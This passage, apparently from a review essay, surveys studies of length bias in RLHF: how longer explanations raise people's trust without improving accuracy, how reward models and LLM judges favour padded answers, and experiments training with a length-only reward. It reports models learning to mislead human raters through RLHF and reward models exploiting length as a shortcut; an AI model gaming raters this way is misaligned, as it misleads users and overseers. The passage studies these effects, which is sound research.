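The length experiment had 179 participants, all native English speakers in the United States, who each judged answers to 40 questions. Two groups of 60 saw multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and history, with answers from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, a Google model. The other 59 saw trivia questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

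Each model chose an answer and then wrote explanations for it. The researchers set no length for the long version and told the model to use as few words as possible for the short one. They also made a version with no explanation, only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

| Model | Long (median words) | Short (median words) | No explanation (median words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 115 | 34 | 9 |
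| PaLM 2 | 64 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95 | 24 | 9 |

Answers at each length were worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, which made nine versions. Each participant saw only one version of the answer to a given question. Across participants, each question appeared about equally often with every version, so question difficulty could not explain a difference between lengths.

Participants gave the AI's answer a higher probability of being correct when it came with a long explanation than with a short one (a Bayes factor of 25), and a higher probability with a short explanation than with none (a Bayes factor above 100). A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. A factor of 25 means the results were 25 times as probable if length affected confidence as if it did not.

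To see whether the extra confidence was justified, Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a participant gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would do this 50% of the time. Participants did so 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none. The Bayes factor for this difference was 0.23, which favors no real difference by about four to one. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information that was missing from the explanations.

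The participants' scores were low partly because the experiment was designed so that "I am sure" appeared as often with wrong answers as with right ones, which misled anyone who took the phrase seriously. In a separate experiment, 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations and scored 59% to 60%. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, the score rose to between 65% and 69%, a larger gain than readers got from another 80 words of explanation.

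The long explanations sometimes had better content. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and the answer was their velocity. GPT-3.5's short explanation contained the false claim that velocity "is conserved in collisions". The long one described how the carts move together after sticking and why their kinetic energy and momentum would differ, so someone who knew physics could have learned more from it.

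Most participants didn't know enough to use such details. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answer after seeing the AI's, and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the AI was right 39% of the time.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue. They cite a similar finding that longer peer reviews seemed more persuasive and informative even when they contained the same information. But participants may have been responding to the additional reasons that longer explanations usually give, rather than to length itself. A reader might also assume that a wrong answer is harder to defend at length, which is truer of people than of language models.

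### Finding planted mistakes

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, tested whether length affects how well people catch an AI's mistakes. They asked 24 people working in fields such as finance and healthcare to judge 15 answers from GPT-5. The questions came from a test of critical thinking and asked, for example, whether a statement depends on a particular assumption. Each 42- to 150-word answer had a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers changed only the conclusion, to make it wrong.

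| Length of answer | Correct judgments when the AI was right (95% interval) | Correct judgments when the AI was wrong (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% (53–85%) | 25% (13–42%) |
| Medium | 81% (72–88%) | 54% (36–71%) |
| Long | 80% (54–93%) | 31% (17–49%) |

People accepted about 75% of the short wrong answers and a slightly smaller share of the short right ones. They judged long answers a little more accurately and medium ones much more accurately. Friedman and colleagues had predicted this and suggest that a medium-length answer gives readers enough structure to engage with the reasoning without overwhelming them.

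The researchers may be right, but their evidence is thin. They sorted the 15 answers into thirds by word count afterward instead of writing each answer at three lengths. That leaves about five answers in each group, only two or three of them with a planted mistake. If one or two of the medium-length mistakes were obvious, that alone could explain the result. The statistical analysis allowed for some questions being harder than others, but having so few questions limits how well it can do this.

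The mistakes were also unusual because the conclusion contradicted the analysis just above it. One participant wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". When a model makes its own mistake, it often writes an analysis that supports it, so a careful reader has no contradiction to notice.

### Answers with and without an explanation

Other experiments compare a bare answer with the same answer plus an explanation. They can't isolate the effect of length, because an explanation adds arguments as well as words. But explanations make up much of the length of chatbot answers, so whether they help readers judge correctness still matters.

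Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer eight factual questions each, with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. Its answer was either a single sentence or a paragraph with an explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, had 125 high school graduates judge an AI's solutions to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the solutions were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each accurate judgment. This table shows how often people accepted the AI's answer in each experiment, leaving out the versions in which Kim and colleagues added links to sources:

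| Experiment | What people saw | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Kim | Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Palod | Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Palod | Answer and arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Palod | Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Palod | Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
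| Palod | Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong without help, which is probably why their participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones.

In both experiments, an explanation arguing for an answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. The increase was larger for right answers, so the explanations may have carried some information, but the difference may also be due to chance. Each percentage from Palod and colleagues is based on about 100 judgments, so it is uncertain by about ten points either way.

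Palod and colleagues call the one-sided explanations and the full reasoning "persuasive but not informative", but people in their study judged solutions more accurately with either than with the answer alone. They judged 53.8% of the solutions accurately when they saw only the answer, 58.3% with arguments for it and 60.4% with the full reasoning. Accuracy was also 60.4% with arguments for and against the answer, but people accepted fewer wrong answers.

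Added text helped more when it gave readers something to check. When Kim and colleagues added links to sources below a one-sentence answer, people accepted more right answers (73.4%) and fewer wrong ones (68.2%). People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, though only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

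### Preferring an answer and being helped by it

Readers can prefer an answer that doesn't help them. RLHF collects only their preferences, so it doesn't measure whether reading an answer helps them get things right.

Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how well each answer was justified, on a scale from 1 to 7. Adding an explanation raised the average rating from 2.6 to 5.5 for right answers and from 2.8 to 5.5 for wrong ones. It also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question, from 71% to 28% when the AI was right and from 65% to 28% when it was wrong. A rater choosing between the two versions of a wrong answer would probably pick the one with the explanation, even though the explanation made people slightly less likely to get the question right.

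Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found a similar gap when 162 people checked facts that an AI had extracted from science articles. About 70% of the facts were correct. People who could read the whole article accepted 71.5% of all the facts, while people who saw an AI's explanation accepted 86.5% and caught fewer mistakes. Yet the people who saw explanations were just as confident, and they found the explanations more useful than the other group found the article. When a fact combined several points, people with the full article were also more accurate overall, so more text did help there, but that text was the original source and not an argument for the AI's answer.

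People's preferences can also fail to reflect a large difference in usefulness. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with errors planted in some of the examples. The most popular format, which gives a plan before the solution, got 13 votes, and plain step-by-step reasoning got 11. People found the error 57% of the time with the plan and 96% of the time with the plain steps. The two-vote difference is too small to show that people prefer the less useful format, and the formats may also have differed in length and detail.

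Training on preferences can widen this gap. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that people approved of a model's answers more often after RLHF, although the answers were not necessarily more correct. The share of answers that people misjudged rose from 42.9% to 58.5% in question answering and from 31.3% to 45.7% in programming. The researchers did not isolate the effect of length, so the longer answers may have contributed little to this increase.

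### From confidence to choosing the longer answer

Steyvers and colleagues' results support one version of the rater-shortcut explanation, in which raters who can't check an answer take a longer explanation as a sign that it is correct. Their participants became more confident without becoming more accurate, and no reward model was involved. Many RLHF raters also judge answers on subjects they don't know well. Even experts may be unable to check an answer if they have too little time to use their knowledge, like the lawyers in *JUDGMENTBENCH* who spent about two minutes on each comparison.

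However, the participants judged one answer at a time and never chose between a long and a short one. Higher confidence in an answer probably makes a rater more likely to choose it, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the preference for length comes from this shortcut. Raters may also prefer an explanation because they want to know why an answer is true, which is a good reason to choose the longer answer even if they can't tell whether the explanation is sound.

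The experiments also used questions with a right answer, but many requests to chatbots don't have one. Someone who asks for gift ideas or an overview of a historical period wants breadth, and a longer answer can be more useful because it covers more. Even for the milk question, a test of correctness wouldn't measure the value of the advice to pour a little out first.

In the real tutoring conversations studied in *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), each extra 100 words in an AI tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding, even after controlling for length. The researchers warn that students who were already more confused may have received longer replies.

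*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) found that in conversations about finance, longer replies went with fewer requests for clarification when they contained little information for their length, but with more requests when they were dense with information. If length causes this difference, a rater who prefers the longer of two low-density replies may be choosing the clearer one, while a rater who prefers the longer of two dense replies would be choosing the one more likely to confuse the user.

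## Reward models and people judging the same pairs

If reward models overvalue length, they should choose padded answers more often than people do when both judge the same pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with shorter and longer versions of 100 answers. Four reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time on average, compared with 33.7% for people.

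Few experiments test so directly whether reward models use length as a shortcut. But the result depends on what the longer versions added and who judged them, and reward models' scores match people's judgments much better on ordinary answers.

### Rewriting each answer twice

A simple way to make a pair is to have a language model lengthen an answer, but the model will probably change other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this with film reviews. They took reviews that began with a vowel, put spelling mistakes into 30% of the words, and had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling without being asked, and one review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Anyone comparing the original with the rewrite would conclude that beginning with a vowel lowers the reward by two points.

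Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time. GPT-4o made the review begin with a vowel again but left the spelling correct, and the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right result, which is that the first letter makes no difference. For a short answer, the method measures the effect of length as

R(answer made longer) − R(longer answer made shorter again)

and averages this over many answers. The original text drops out of the comparison.

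Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models and found a much smaller effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested. They say that length bias in reward models may be "mainly an artifact" of the plain comparison. If so, long answers score well largely because they differ from short ones in other ways, as the better-content explanation predicts. Reber and colleagues collected no human choices, so they couldn't tell whether the remaining effect was larger than people's preference for length.

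The method relies on two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must be the same in both directions, and they must add the same amount to the reward whatever the length of the answer. Corrected spelling probably meets both conditions. Rewriting for length is more of a problem, because a model tends to add facts when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one. These changes don't cancel out, so the longer version may still contain more information.

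### What people and reward models chose

Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 one-sentence English questions from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o answer each "in the most helpful way". They told GPT-4o to make the answer longer "but change *nothing* else", then to shorten the result, again changing nothing else. Each pair consists of these two rewrites.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The 300 participants lived in the United States or the United Kingdom and had passed a screening test for AI work. They could call a tie and had to explain their choice in writing. The majority chose the longer version in 30 of the 89 pairs that remained after the researchers excluded ties and fully split votes.

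The reward models had between 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and all four had learned from Skywork, a collection of several preference datasets. Three LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also compared the answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues use two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the model chooses the longer version

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's

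A reward model can favor a trait as often as people do and still make different choices on individual pairs. The study also tested flattering versions of answers. People and reward models chose these about equally often, but their choices differed on 40.6% of the pairs.

Reward models' preference for the longer versions was 10 points above an even split and people's was 16 points below it, a gap of 26 points. The gap is due more to people rejecting the longer versions than to reward models favoring them. The reward models' preference was mild, which is consistent with the small effects that Reber and colleagues found.

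Skew also ignores the size of the lead, so it can't predict how much longer a policy's answers would become.

With only 89 pairs, the true human rate could plausibly be from 24% to 44%, which is still well below 60%. But the four reward models shared training data, so they are not independent tests.

### How much the raters disagreed

People disagreed with each other about length more than about any other feature in the study. Their agreement score was 71.9%, where a unanimous vote counts as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so only about 14 of the 89 votes were unanimous. Three people voting by coin toss would be unanimous a quarter of the time, or in about 22 votes. Some dissenting votes may have been for a tie, which would lower the score, but most raters did not find the shorter version obviously better.

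Majority voting makes a weak preference look stronger. If raters voted independently and all pairs were equally close, the longer version would need about 39% of individual votes to win 34% of the majorities.

This disagreement also makes miscalibration hard to interpret. Bharadwaj and colleagues chart miscalibration for length but don't give the number. Their averages and confidence intervals imply a rate of about 42%. At that rate, the reward models chose the longer version and people the shorter one in about 34% of pairs, and the reverse happened in about 8%. But if all pairs were equally close, a second group of three people would disagree with the first group's majority on about 45% of them.

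The gap in skew is better evidence, because random disagreement would move the human rate toward 50%, not away from it.

The paper's headline correlations are even less informative about length, because they average it with four other features: list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Across the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. People's preferences differed widely by feature. They chose the version with more jargon only 20.9% of the time, but chose the more structured version about as often as the reward models did (almost 90% of the time).

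For length alone, the choice rates correspond to correlations of about −0.33 for people and +0.20 for the reward models. By this measure, people tended to choose the shorter version and the reward models the longer one, and length predicted people's choices better than the reward models'. These figures use only which version is longer, while the paper plots correlations based on the difference in tokens, so its values may differ somewhat.

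### What GPT-4o added

The results would mean something different if the longer versions contained useful detail. In the paper's example, the original 10-word sentence says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The 41-word version adds a useful recommendation to jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day. It also replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification through resistance training".

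A reader might prefer the short sentence because the long one is badly written. The reward models chose versions with more jargon 47.5% of the time, while people chose them 20.9% of the time, so different judgments of wording could explain part of the gap on length.

The shorter version may also have had an advantage because GPT-4o wrote it by condensing the longer one, so it could keep the most useful points and drop the rest. People who prefer a good summary to the original are not necessarily averse to detail. In terms of the milk question, these pairs are closer to padded against terse than to detailed against terse, though they don't fit either exactly.

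That makes them suitable for testing the reward-model shortcut, but a poor test of whether people want longer answers in general.

### Whose choices had the reward models learned?

The reward models were trained on the choices of people other than the participants. So a reward model could correctly predict one group's preference for longer answers and still fail to match the choices of another group that prefers shorter ones. By the definition used here, that mismatch would not be a reward-model shortcut.

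Bharadwaj and colleagues partly address this by examining 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. They report that length correlated with the preferred answer about as strongly there as in their own experiment. If so, the training labels did not favor longer answers either, and the reward models' preference probably came from somewhere else.

Lists are one possible source. When only one of two answers in the training sample was structured as a list, that answer had the preferred label 65.5% of the time. Answers with lists are often longer, and a reward model might learn to give higher scores for both features. The paper treats the labels as human choices, but some of the datasets in the collection, such as OffsetBias, are synthetic. A cleaner experiment would train a reward model on one group's choices and then have the same group judge the rewritten pairs.

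### People and LLM judges on ordinary answers

People's and models' preferences for length look much more alike when they compare answers that nobody deliberately lengthened. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in the *AlpacaEval* documentation how often people and LLM judges preferred the longer of two answers that differed by more than 30 characters, about five words. They also report how often each judge agreed with the majority of human raters.

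| Judge | Preferred the longer answer | Agreed with human majority |
|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4, AlpacaEval prompt | 68% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 65% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4, AlpacaFarm prompt | 60% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4, LMSYS prompt | 74% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 65% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning first (listed twice) | 67% and 61% | 68.6% and 65.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79% | 67.5% |
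| Claude | 66% | 65.3% |
| text-davinci-003 | 70% | 64.1% |
| ChatGPT | 59% | 57.3% |
| Length heuristic | 100% | 62.2% |

Most of the judges preferred longer answers at a rate within six points of people's, but Llama 3 and GPT-4 with the LMSYS prompt favored length considerably more. GPT-4's rate ranged from 60% to 74% depending on the prompt, so a single figure for its length bias would be misleading. ChatGPT had the lowest rate, but it also agreed with people the least, so its choices may have been closer to random. The documentation gives Claude's rate as 62% elsewhere.

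The length heuristic matched the majority's choice almost as often as an individual person did. Li and colleagues doubt that this reflects what people really want and suspect it is due more to how they collected the choices. They found that their crowd workers tended to favor length and lists over factual accuracy.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023), by Dubois, Li and colleagues, introduced a system for testing RLHF methods with simulated raters. Crowd workers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and the simulated raters 64%. Crowd workers preferred answers with lists 69% of the time, and the simulated raters 63%.

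This similarity is partly by design. The researchers tuned the simulated raters' prompts to reproduce human judgments, including preferences about style. They also told one of the 13 simulated raters to prefer long answers and another to prefer short ones. They kept the 16 of 34 human candidates who agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of test questions. They later removed a worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, which slightly raised the measured agreement between the remaining workers and GPT-4.

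Human and simulated choices also had almost the same effect on reward models. The researchers trained one reward model on each kind of choice, drew several answers from the starting model and kept the one with the highest score:

| Answers drawn | Kept answer, human choices | Kept answer, simulated choices |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 479 characters | 483 characters |
| 16 | 565 characters | 571 characters |
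| 128 | 680 characters | 705 characters |

The starting model's ordinary answers averaged 278 characters. A reward model trained on an LLM judge's choices can learn to favor long answers about as strongly as one trained on human choices. This similarity doesn't show that either reward model matched its raters, because both could have exaggerated their raters' preference for length in the same way.

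One trained model's answer shows why raters might favor longer text and still be misled by it. When asked "Who made Berlin?", the starting model replied that the German people did. After training on human choices, the model gave a paragraph of history from the 12th century to the Cold War. This answer is far more informative, but it wrongly calls Otto von Bismarck the city's mayor.

### When the difference in length is very large

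People and LLM judges may disagree when one answer is far longer than the other. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared people's preferences with GPT-4o's on answers to Chinese prompts. Both tended to favor the longer answer when the difference was moderate, but people tended to choose the shorter one when the difference was very large. Wen and colleagues report this reversal only for people and describe the preferences overall as not very pronounced.

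The 29 professional annotators each completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes, and could look up facts. GPT-4o had instructions not to let length affect its judgment, but it still tended to favor moderately longer answers.

Even after annotators discarded the worst answers, the longest ones left may have been worse in other ways, which could explain part of the reversal. Some of the models, for example, produced garbled Chinese. The same problem affects *PARIKSHA*, where people's preference for longer answers also weakened when the difference in length was large.

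The average lengths also suggest that GPT-4o favored longer answers more than people did. In the training data that Wen and colleagues built, GPT-4o's chosen answers averaged 458 characters and its rejected ones 394. In the part that people labeled, the averages were 440 and 433. In both parts of the separate benchmark, where people labeled every pair, the chosen answers were slightly shorter than the rejected ones. These sets contain different prompts, so the labelers may not be the only reason the lengths differ.

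Wen and colleagues then trained reward models on GPT-4o's labels and tested how well the models predicted people's choices. They also balanced the labels by removing pairs until the longer answer won as often as it lost.

| Training labels | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on users' prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.8% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4o, balanced for length | 79.0% | 76.8% |
| People | 85.2% | 82.3% |

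Balancing improved accuracy even though it left less data, which is evidence that GPT-4o's labels had a preference for length that people didn't share. But balancing closed only about a sixth of the gap to human labels on public prompts and a third on users' prompts, so most of the disagreement was probably about something other than length. The reward model trained on human labels also had an advantage unrelated to length, because people labeled its training data and the test data under the same guidelines.

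### Why the human rates differ so much

People chose the longer answer 62% to 64% of the time in the AlpacaFarm data, but 34% of the time in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues. The models' rates differed much less. Most LLM judges chose the longer answer 59% to 70% of the time on ordinary pairs, and the reward models chose it 60% of the time on the rewritten pairs.

The simplest explanation is that longer answers in the ordinary pairs usually contained more of what people wanted. A judge that valued content and one that valued length would then make many of the same choices. In the rewritten pairs, the extra words added less, so people stopped choosing the longer answers while the reward models continued to choose them. We would expect this pattern if reward models used length as a shortcut, though the two comparisons used different models.

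The starting length may also matter. Answers from AlpacaFarm's starting model averaged about 45 words, and an extra sentence can easily improve an answer that short. GPT-4o's original answers were already written to be as helpful as possible, so there was probably less to add when it lengthened them. Extra length also mattered far more among short answers in the French arena votes.

The raters also worked differently. AlpacaFarm's crowd workers took about 37 seconds per comparison. Bharadwaj and colleagues estimated three to four minutes for their task, asked for detailed reasons and warned that they would reject careless work. Quick raters may rely more on length, so AlpacaFarm's workers might have chosen some of the padded versions too. Time probably isn't the whole explanation, because the Chinese annotators took far longer and still tended to favor moderately longer answers.

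Reward models also differ from each other in how they score length. *One Bias After Another* finds that an older reward model, based on DeBERTa, rewards wordy answers to math questions, while some of the best recent ones penalize them. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also reports that standard reward models gave lower scores to longer math solutions. This second result compares solutions to different problems, and the longer ones may belong to harder problems. Neither result includes human choices between the same answers, so the lower scores could reflect a bias against length or correctly predict that people would find the longer solutions tedious.

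## Training with length as the only reward

Comparing choices on the same pairs can show that a reward model favors longer answers, but not how much of RLHF's benefit depends on length. To test this, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that measures only length. According to LLM judges, the resulting policies improved about as much as policies from ordinary RLHF.

On two of the three datasets, picking longer answers from the starting model brought little or no improvement, so the length-only reward probably changed more than length. The experiment therefore supports a weaker claim than the usual reading, given in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), that in chatbot training "length explains most of the apparent gain".

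Singhal and colleagues used Llama models with 7 billion parameters and the WebGPT, Stack Exchange and RLCD datasets. For each dataset, they trained a reward model and then used PPO with β = 0.04 to train a policy against it. The average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. DPO also lengthened answers, to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack Exchange and 68 on RLCD.

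The growth in answer length depends on the reward as well as on reinforcement learning. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model to score answers for harmlessness. Its scores were slightly lower for longer answers (a correlation of about −0.3), and reinforcement learning with it did not lengthen answers.

The WebGPT figure of 230 tokens may overstate the answer length that the reward model encouraged. Answers on that dataset were limited to 156 tokens in training but 256 in testing. A policy that has learned to keep writing until the training limit has not been trained to stop at any point beyond it.

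### How much of the gain remains at equal length

Before trying the length-only reward, Singhal and colleagues estimated how much of the trained policies' gain in reward did not come from the change in length. For each policy, they sorted its answers and the starting model's into length bins 20 tokens wide. In each bin, they subtracted the starting model's average reward from the trained policy's. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers, and divided the result by the total gain in reward.

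Suppose there are only two length bins. The starting model writes 80% short answers, which score 0, and 20% long ones, which score 1, so its average is 0.2. After training, short answers score 0.1 and long ones 1.1, but 80% of answers are now long, so the average rises by 0.7 to 0.9. Within each bin the score rises by only 0.1, so about 14% of the gain remains when we compare answers of equal length.

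| Dataset | Total gain in reward | Gain at similar length | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The WebGPT and Stack Exchange figures are based on few comparisons, because the trained policy wrote few answers as short as the starting model's. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with policies trained under a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept WebGPT answers closer to their starting lengths. The shares were 15% for WebGPT, 57% for Stack Exchange and 19% for RLCD. The WebGPT share is still small, though the earlier figure of 2% is probably too low.

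Stack Exchange may have a higher share because the starting model's answers there were already close to the maximum length, so the policy had little room to gain reward by writing more.

Another weakness is that answers in the same length bin can belong to different questions. The trained policy writes 200 tokens even for ordinary questions. If the starting model does so only when a question needs that many, its answers in that bin will more often be the right length, which could make the gain at equal length look smaller than it is.

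The shares also describe the reward model's scores, not the answers' quality. If a reward model counted only useful facts, and both models' answers were equally dense with them, the analysis would still find no gain at equal length. So 2% is compatible with the better-content explanation, provided the longer answers contained more useful information.

Some answers improved after ordinary RLHF. In one WebGPT example, a user asked which of four mixtures a magnet would separate. The starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups, while the trained model correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails and went through the other options. Another user asked why a single closed eye seems to see nothing, while closing both eyes produces black. The trained model replied that the brain interprets the missing input from one eye as darkness, which contradicts what the user had described. It then added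 several sentences about depth perception and blind spots.

### The length-only reward

For the main experiment, the reward for an answer was

1 − |length / L − 1|

where L is a target length. An answer of exactly L tokens gets a reward of 1, and an answer half as long gets 0.5. So does one that is half as long again. Singhal and colleagues set L to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack Exchange and 120 for RLCD, values that they found lengthened answers without making them too long. The reward therefore includes a human judgment about how long is long enough, but nothing about content.

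They also tested the same reward without a KL penalty, and a simpler baseline with no further training, in which the starting model wrote eight answers to each question and they kept the longest. Simulated raters from *AlpacaFarm* compared each set of answers with the starting model's ordinary ones on 500 questions per dataset. The table gives win rates, with average lengths in parentheses.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
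|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118 tokens) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167 tokens) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight | 48% (141 tokens) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Each win rate is uncertain by about four percentage points either way, so the first two rows are indistinguishable. A reward model trained on thousands of comparisons did not do measurably better than a formula based only on length.

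On WebGPT, the length-only policy reached 56% by adding 18 tokens to the average answer, while ordinary RLHF added 130 and reached 58%. If the first 18 tokens or so account for most of the improvement, the remaining tokens barely raised the score, even with judges that tend to favor length. That is hard to explain if answers got longer mainly because they were getting better.

### Longer answers that did not win

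The last row of the table is evidence that judges did not simply reward length, since the longer answers won less often. On WebGPT, answers chosen as the longest of eight averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the shorter answers from the length-only policy won 56%. On RLCD, the shorter answers' win rate was 12 points higher.

Singhal and colleagues infer that training with the length-only reward also changed answers in ways other than length. They hypothesize that the KL penalty caused these other changes. All answers of the same length get the same reward, whether they list reasons or repeat one sentence. Repetitive text is improbable under the starting model, so it incurs a larger KL penalty. The model can therefore write more with the smallest penalty by producing the kind of long answer that the starting model was already likely to write, and such answers tend to be more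 descriptive.

The policies trained without the penalty provide some support. On RLCD, removing it lowered the win rate from 64% to 51%. On WebGPT the win rate fell by only three points, which could be chance, and on Stack Exchange it barely changed. But the policies without the penalty also wrote much longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD, averaging 163 tokens on RLCD against a target of 120. They may have lost comparisons because their answers were too long rather than repetitive.

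*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes the failure Singhal and colleagues had in mind. When a reward favors surface features such as length and the KL penalty is weak, the policy can drift into loops or nonsense while its reward stays steady or rises.

The KL penalty cannot be the whole explanation, though. When the reward depends only on length, the optimal policy changes the probability of all equally long answers to a question by the same factor. It would write the same 118-token answers as the starting model, just more often. Keeping the longest of eight answers also selects on length alone, so at any given length its answers should be as good as the optimal policy's.

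That leaves two likely reasons for the gap. First, keeping the longest of eight answers favors accidents, such as an answer in which the starting model failed to stop, so many of the answers may ramble even though the average is 141 tokens. Second, PPO doesn't reach the theoretical optimum. It adjusts a network that produces every answer, so rewarding length may strengthen a general habit, such as giving reasons, that also improves answers of ordinary length. Singhal and colleagues did not test either possibility.

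The exception is Stack Exchange, where the longest-of-eight answers did about as well as everything else. The starting model's answers may have been so poor that almost any fuller answer looked better. When asked how to detect an unplugged power cord on a phone running Symbian, the starting model gave little more than three links. After ordinary RLHF, the policy wrote a confident paragraph with code, but much of the advice was about Android.

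### What the reward models had learned

Singhal and colleagues attribute the growth in length to the reward models. They had the starting model write eight answers to each question and measured how strongly reward correlated with length within each set.

| Dataset | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack Exchange | 70% | 0.55 |
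| RLCD | 80% | 0.67 |

If lengths and scores are roughly normal, a correlation of 0.72 means that the WebGPT reward model scores the longer of two answers higher about 76% of the time. Raters chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time. This gap doesn't prove that the reward model exaggerated the raters' preference. If raters had a 55.7% chance of choosing the longer answer in every pair, a perfect reward model would score that answer slightly higher every time.

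On WebGPT, the reward model probably gave length more weight than the raters did. Ordinary RLHF raised the reward by 0.82 points and the average length by 130 tokens, or about 0.006 points per token, and nearly all of the reward gain was associated with the increase in length. Raters chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time. If they had given length the same weight as the reward model, that rate would mean the two answers in a typical pair differed by about 40 tokens. The typical difference was probably well above 40, since WebGPT answers average 169 tokens. If it was 100 tokens, the reward model gave length roughly two and a half times as much weight as the raters did. This is a rough estimate, not a measurement.

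The reward per token doesn't fully explain the growth either. With a target of 156 tokens, the length-only reward on WebGPT added 1/156 of a point (about 0.0064) per token, about the same as the learned reward. Yet answers grew by only 18 tokens with the length-only reward, compared with 130 with the learned reward. The learned reward may also have favored features that make answers longer, such as extra reasons or caveats, or the two training runs may have differed in other settings.

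To find out how the reward models came to depend on length, Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs of answers through training. After each of the last four of five passes through the data, they recorded each model's confidence in a pair, which is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. A large positive number is a confident correct prediction, and a large negative number is a confident mistake.

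For most pairs, the average confidence stayed near zero, so the reward models learned little from them. When a reward model was confident, it usually scored the longer answer higher, whether or not the rater had chosen that answer. This pattern was strongest on WebGPT, which also had the smallest gain when answers of equal length were compared.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that the reward models learned to rely on length from a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer was better. When they removed the pairs in the middle range of confidence and retrained on the rest, the correlation with length remained, which fits that explanation. They also tried a reward model with 13 billion parameters, but it was only marginally more accurate.

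These results are good evidence that the reward models relied on length, but weaker evidence that they relied on it too much. Suppose raters choose a much longer answer 60% of the time. A reward model that has learned this correctly will score the longer answer higher in all such pairs. It will be wrong in 40% of them, always by favoring the longer answer. Showing that a model relies on length too much would require checking whether raters choose the longer answer as often as the gap between the two reward scores predicts.

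### A longer run with no target length

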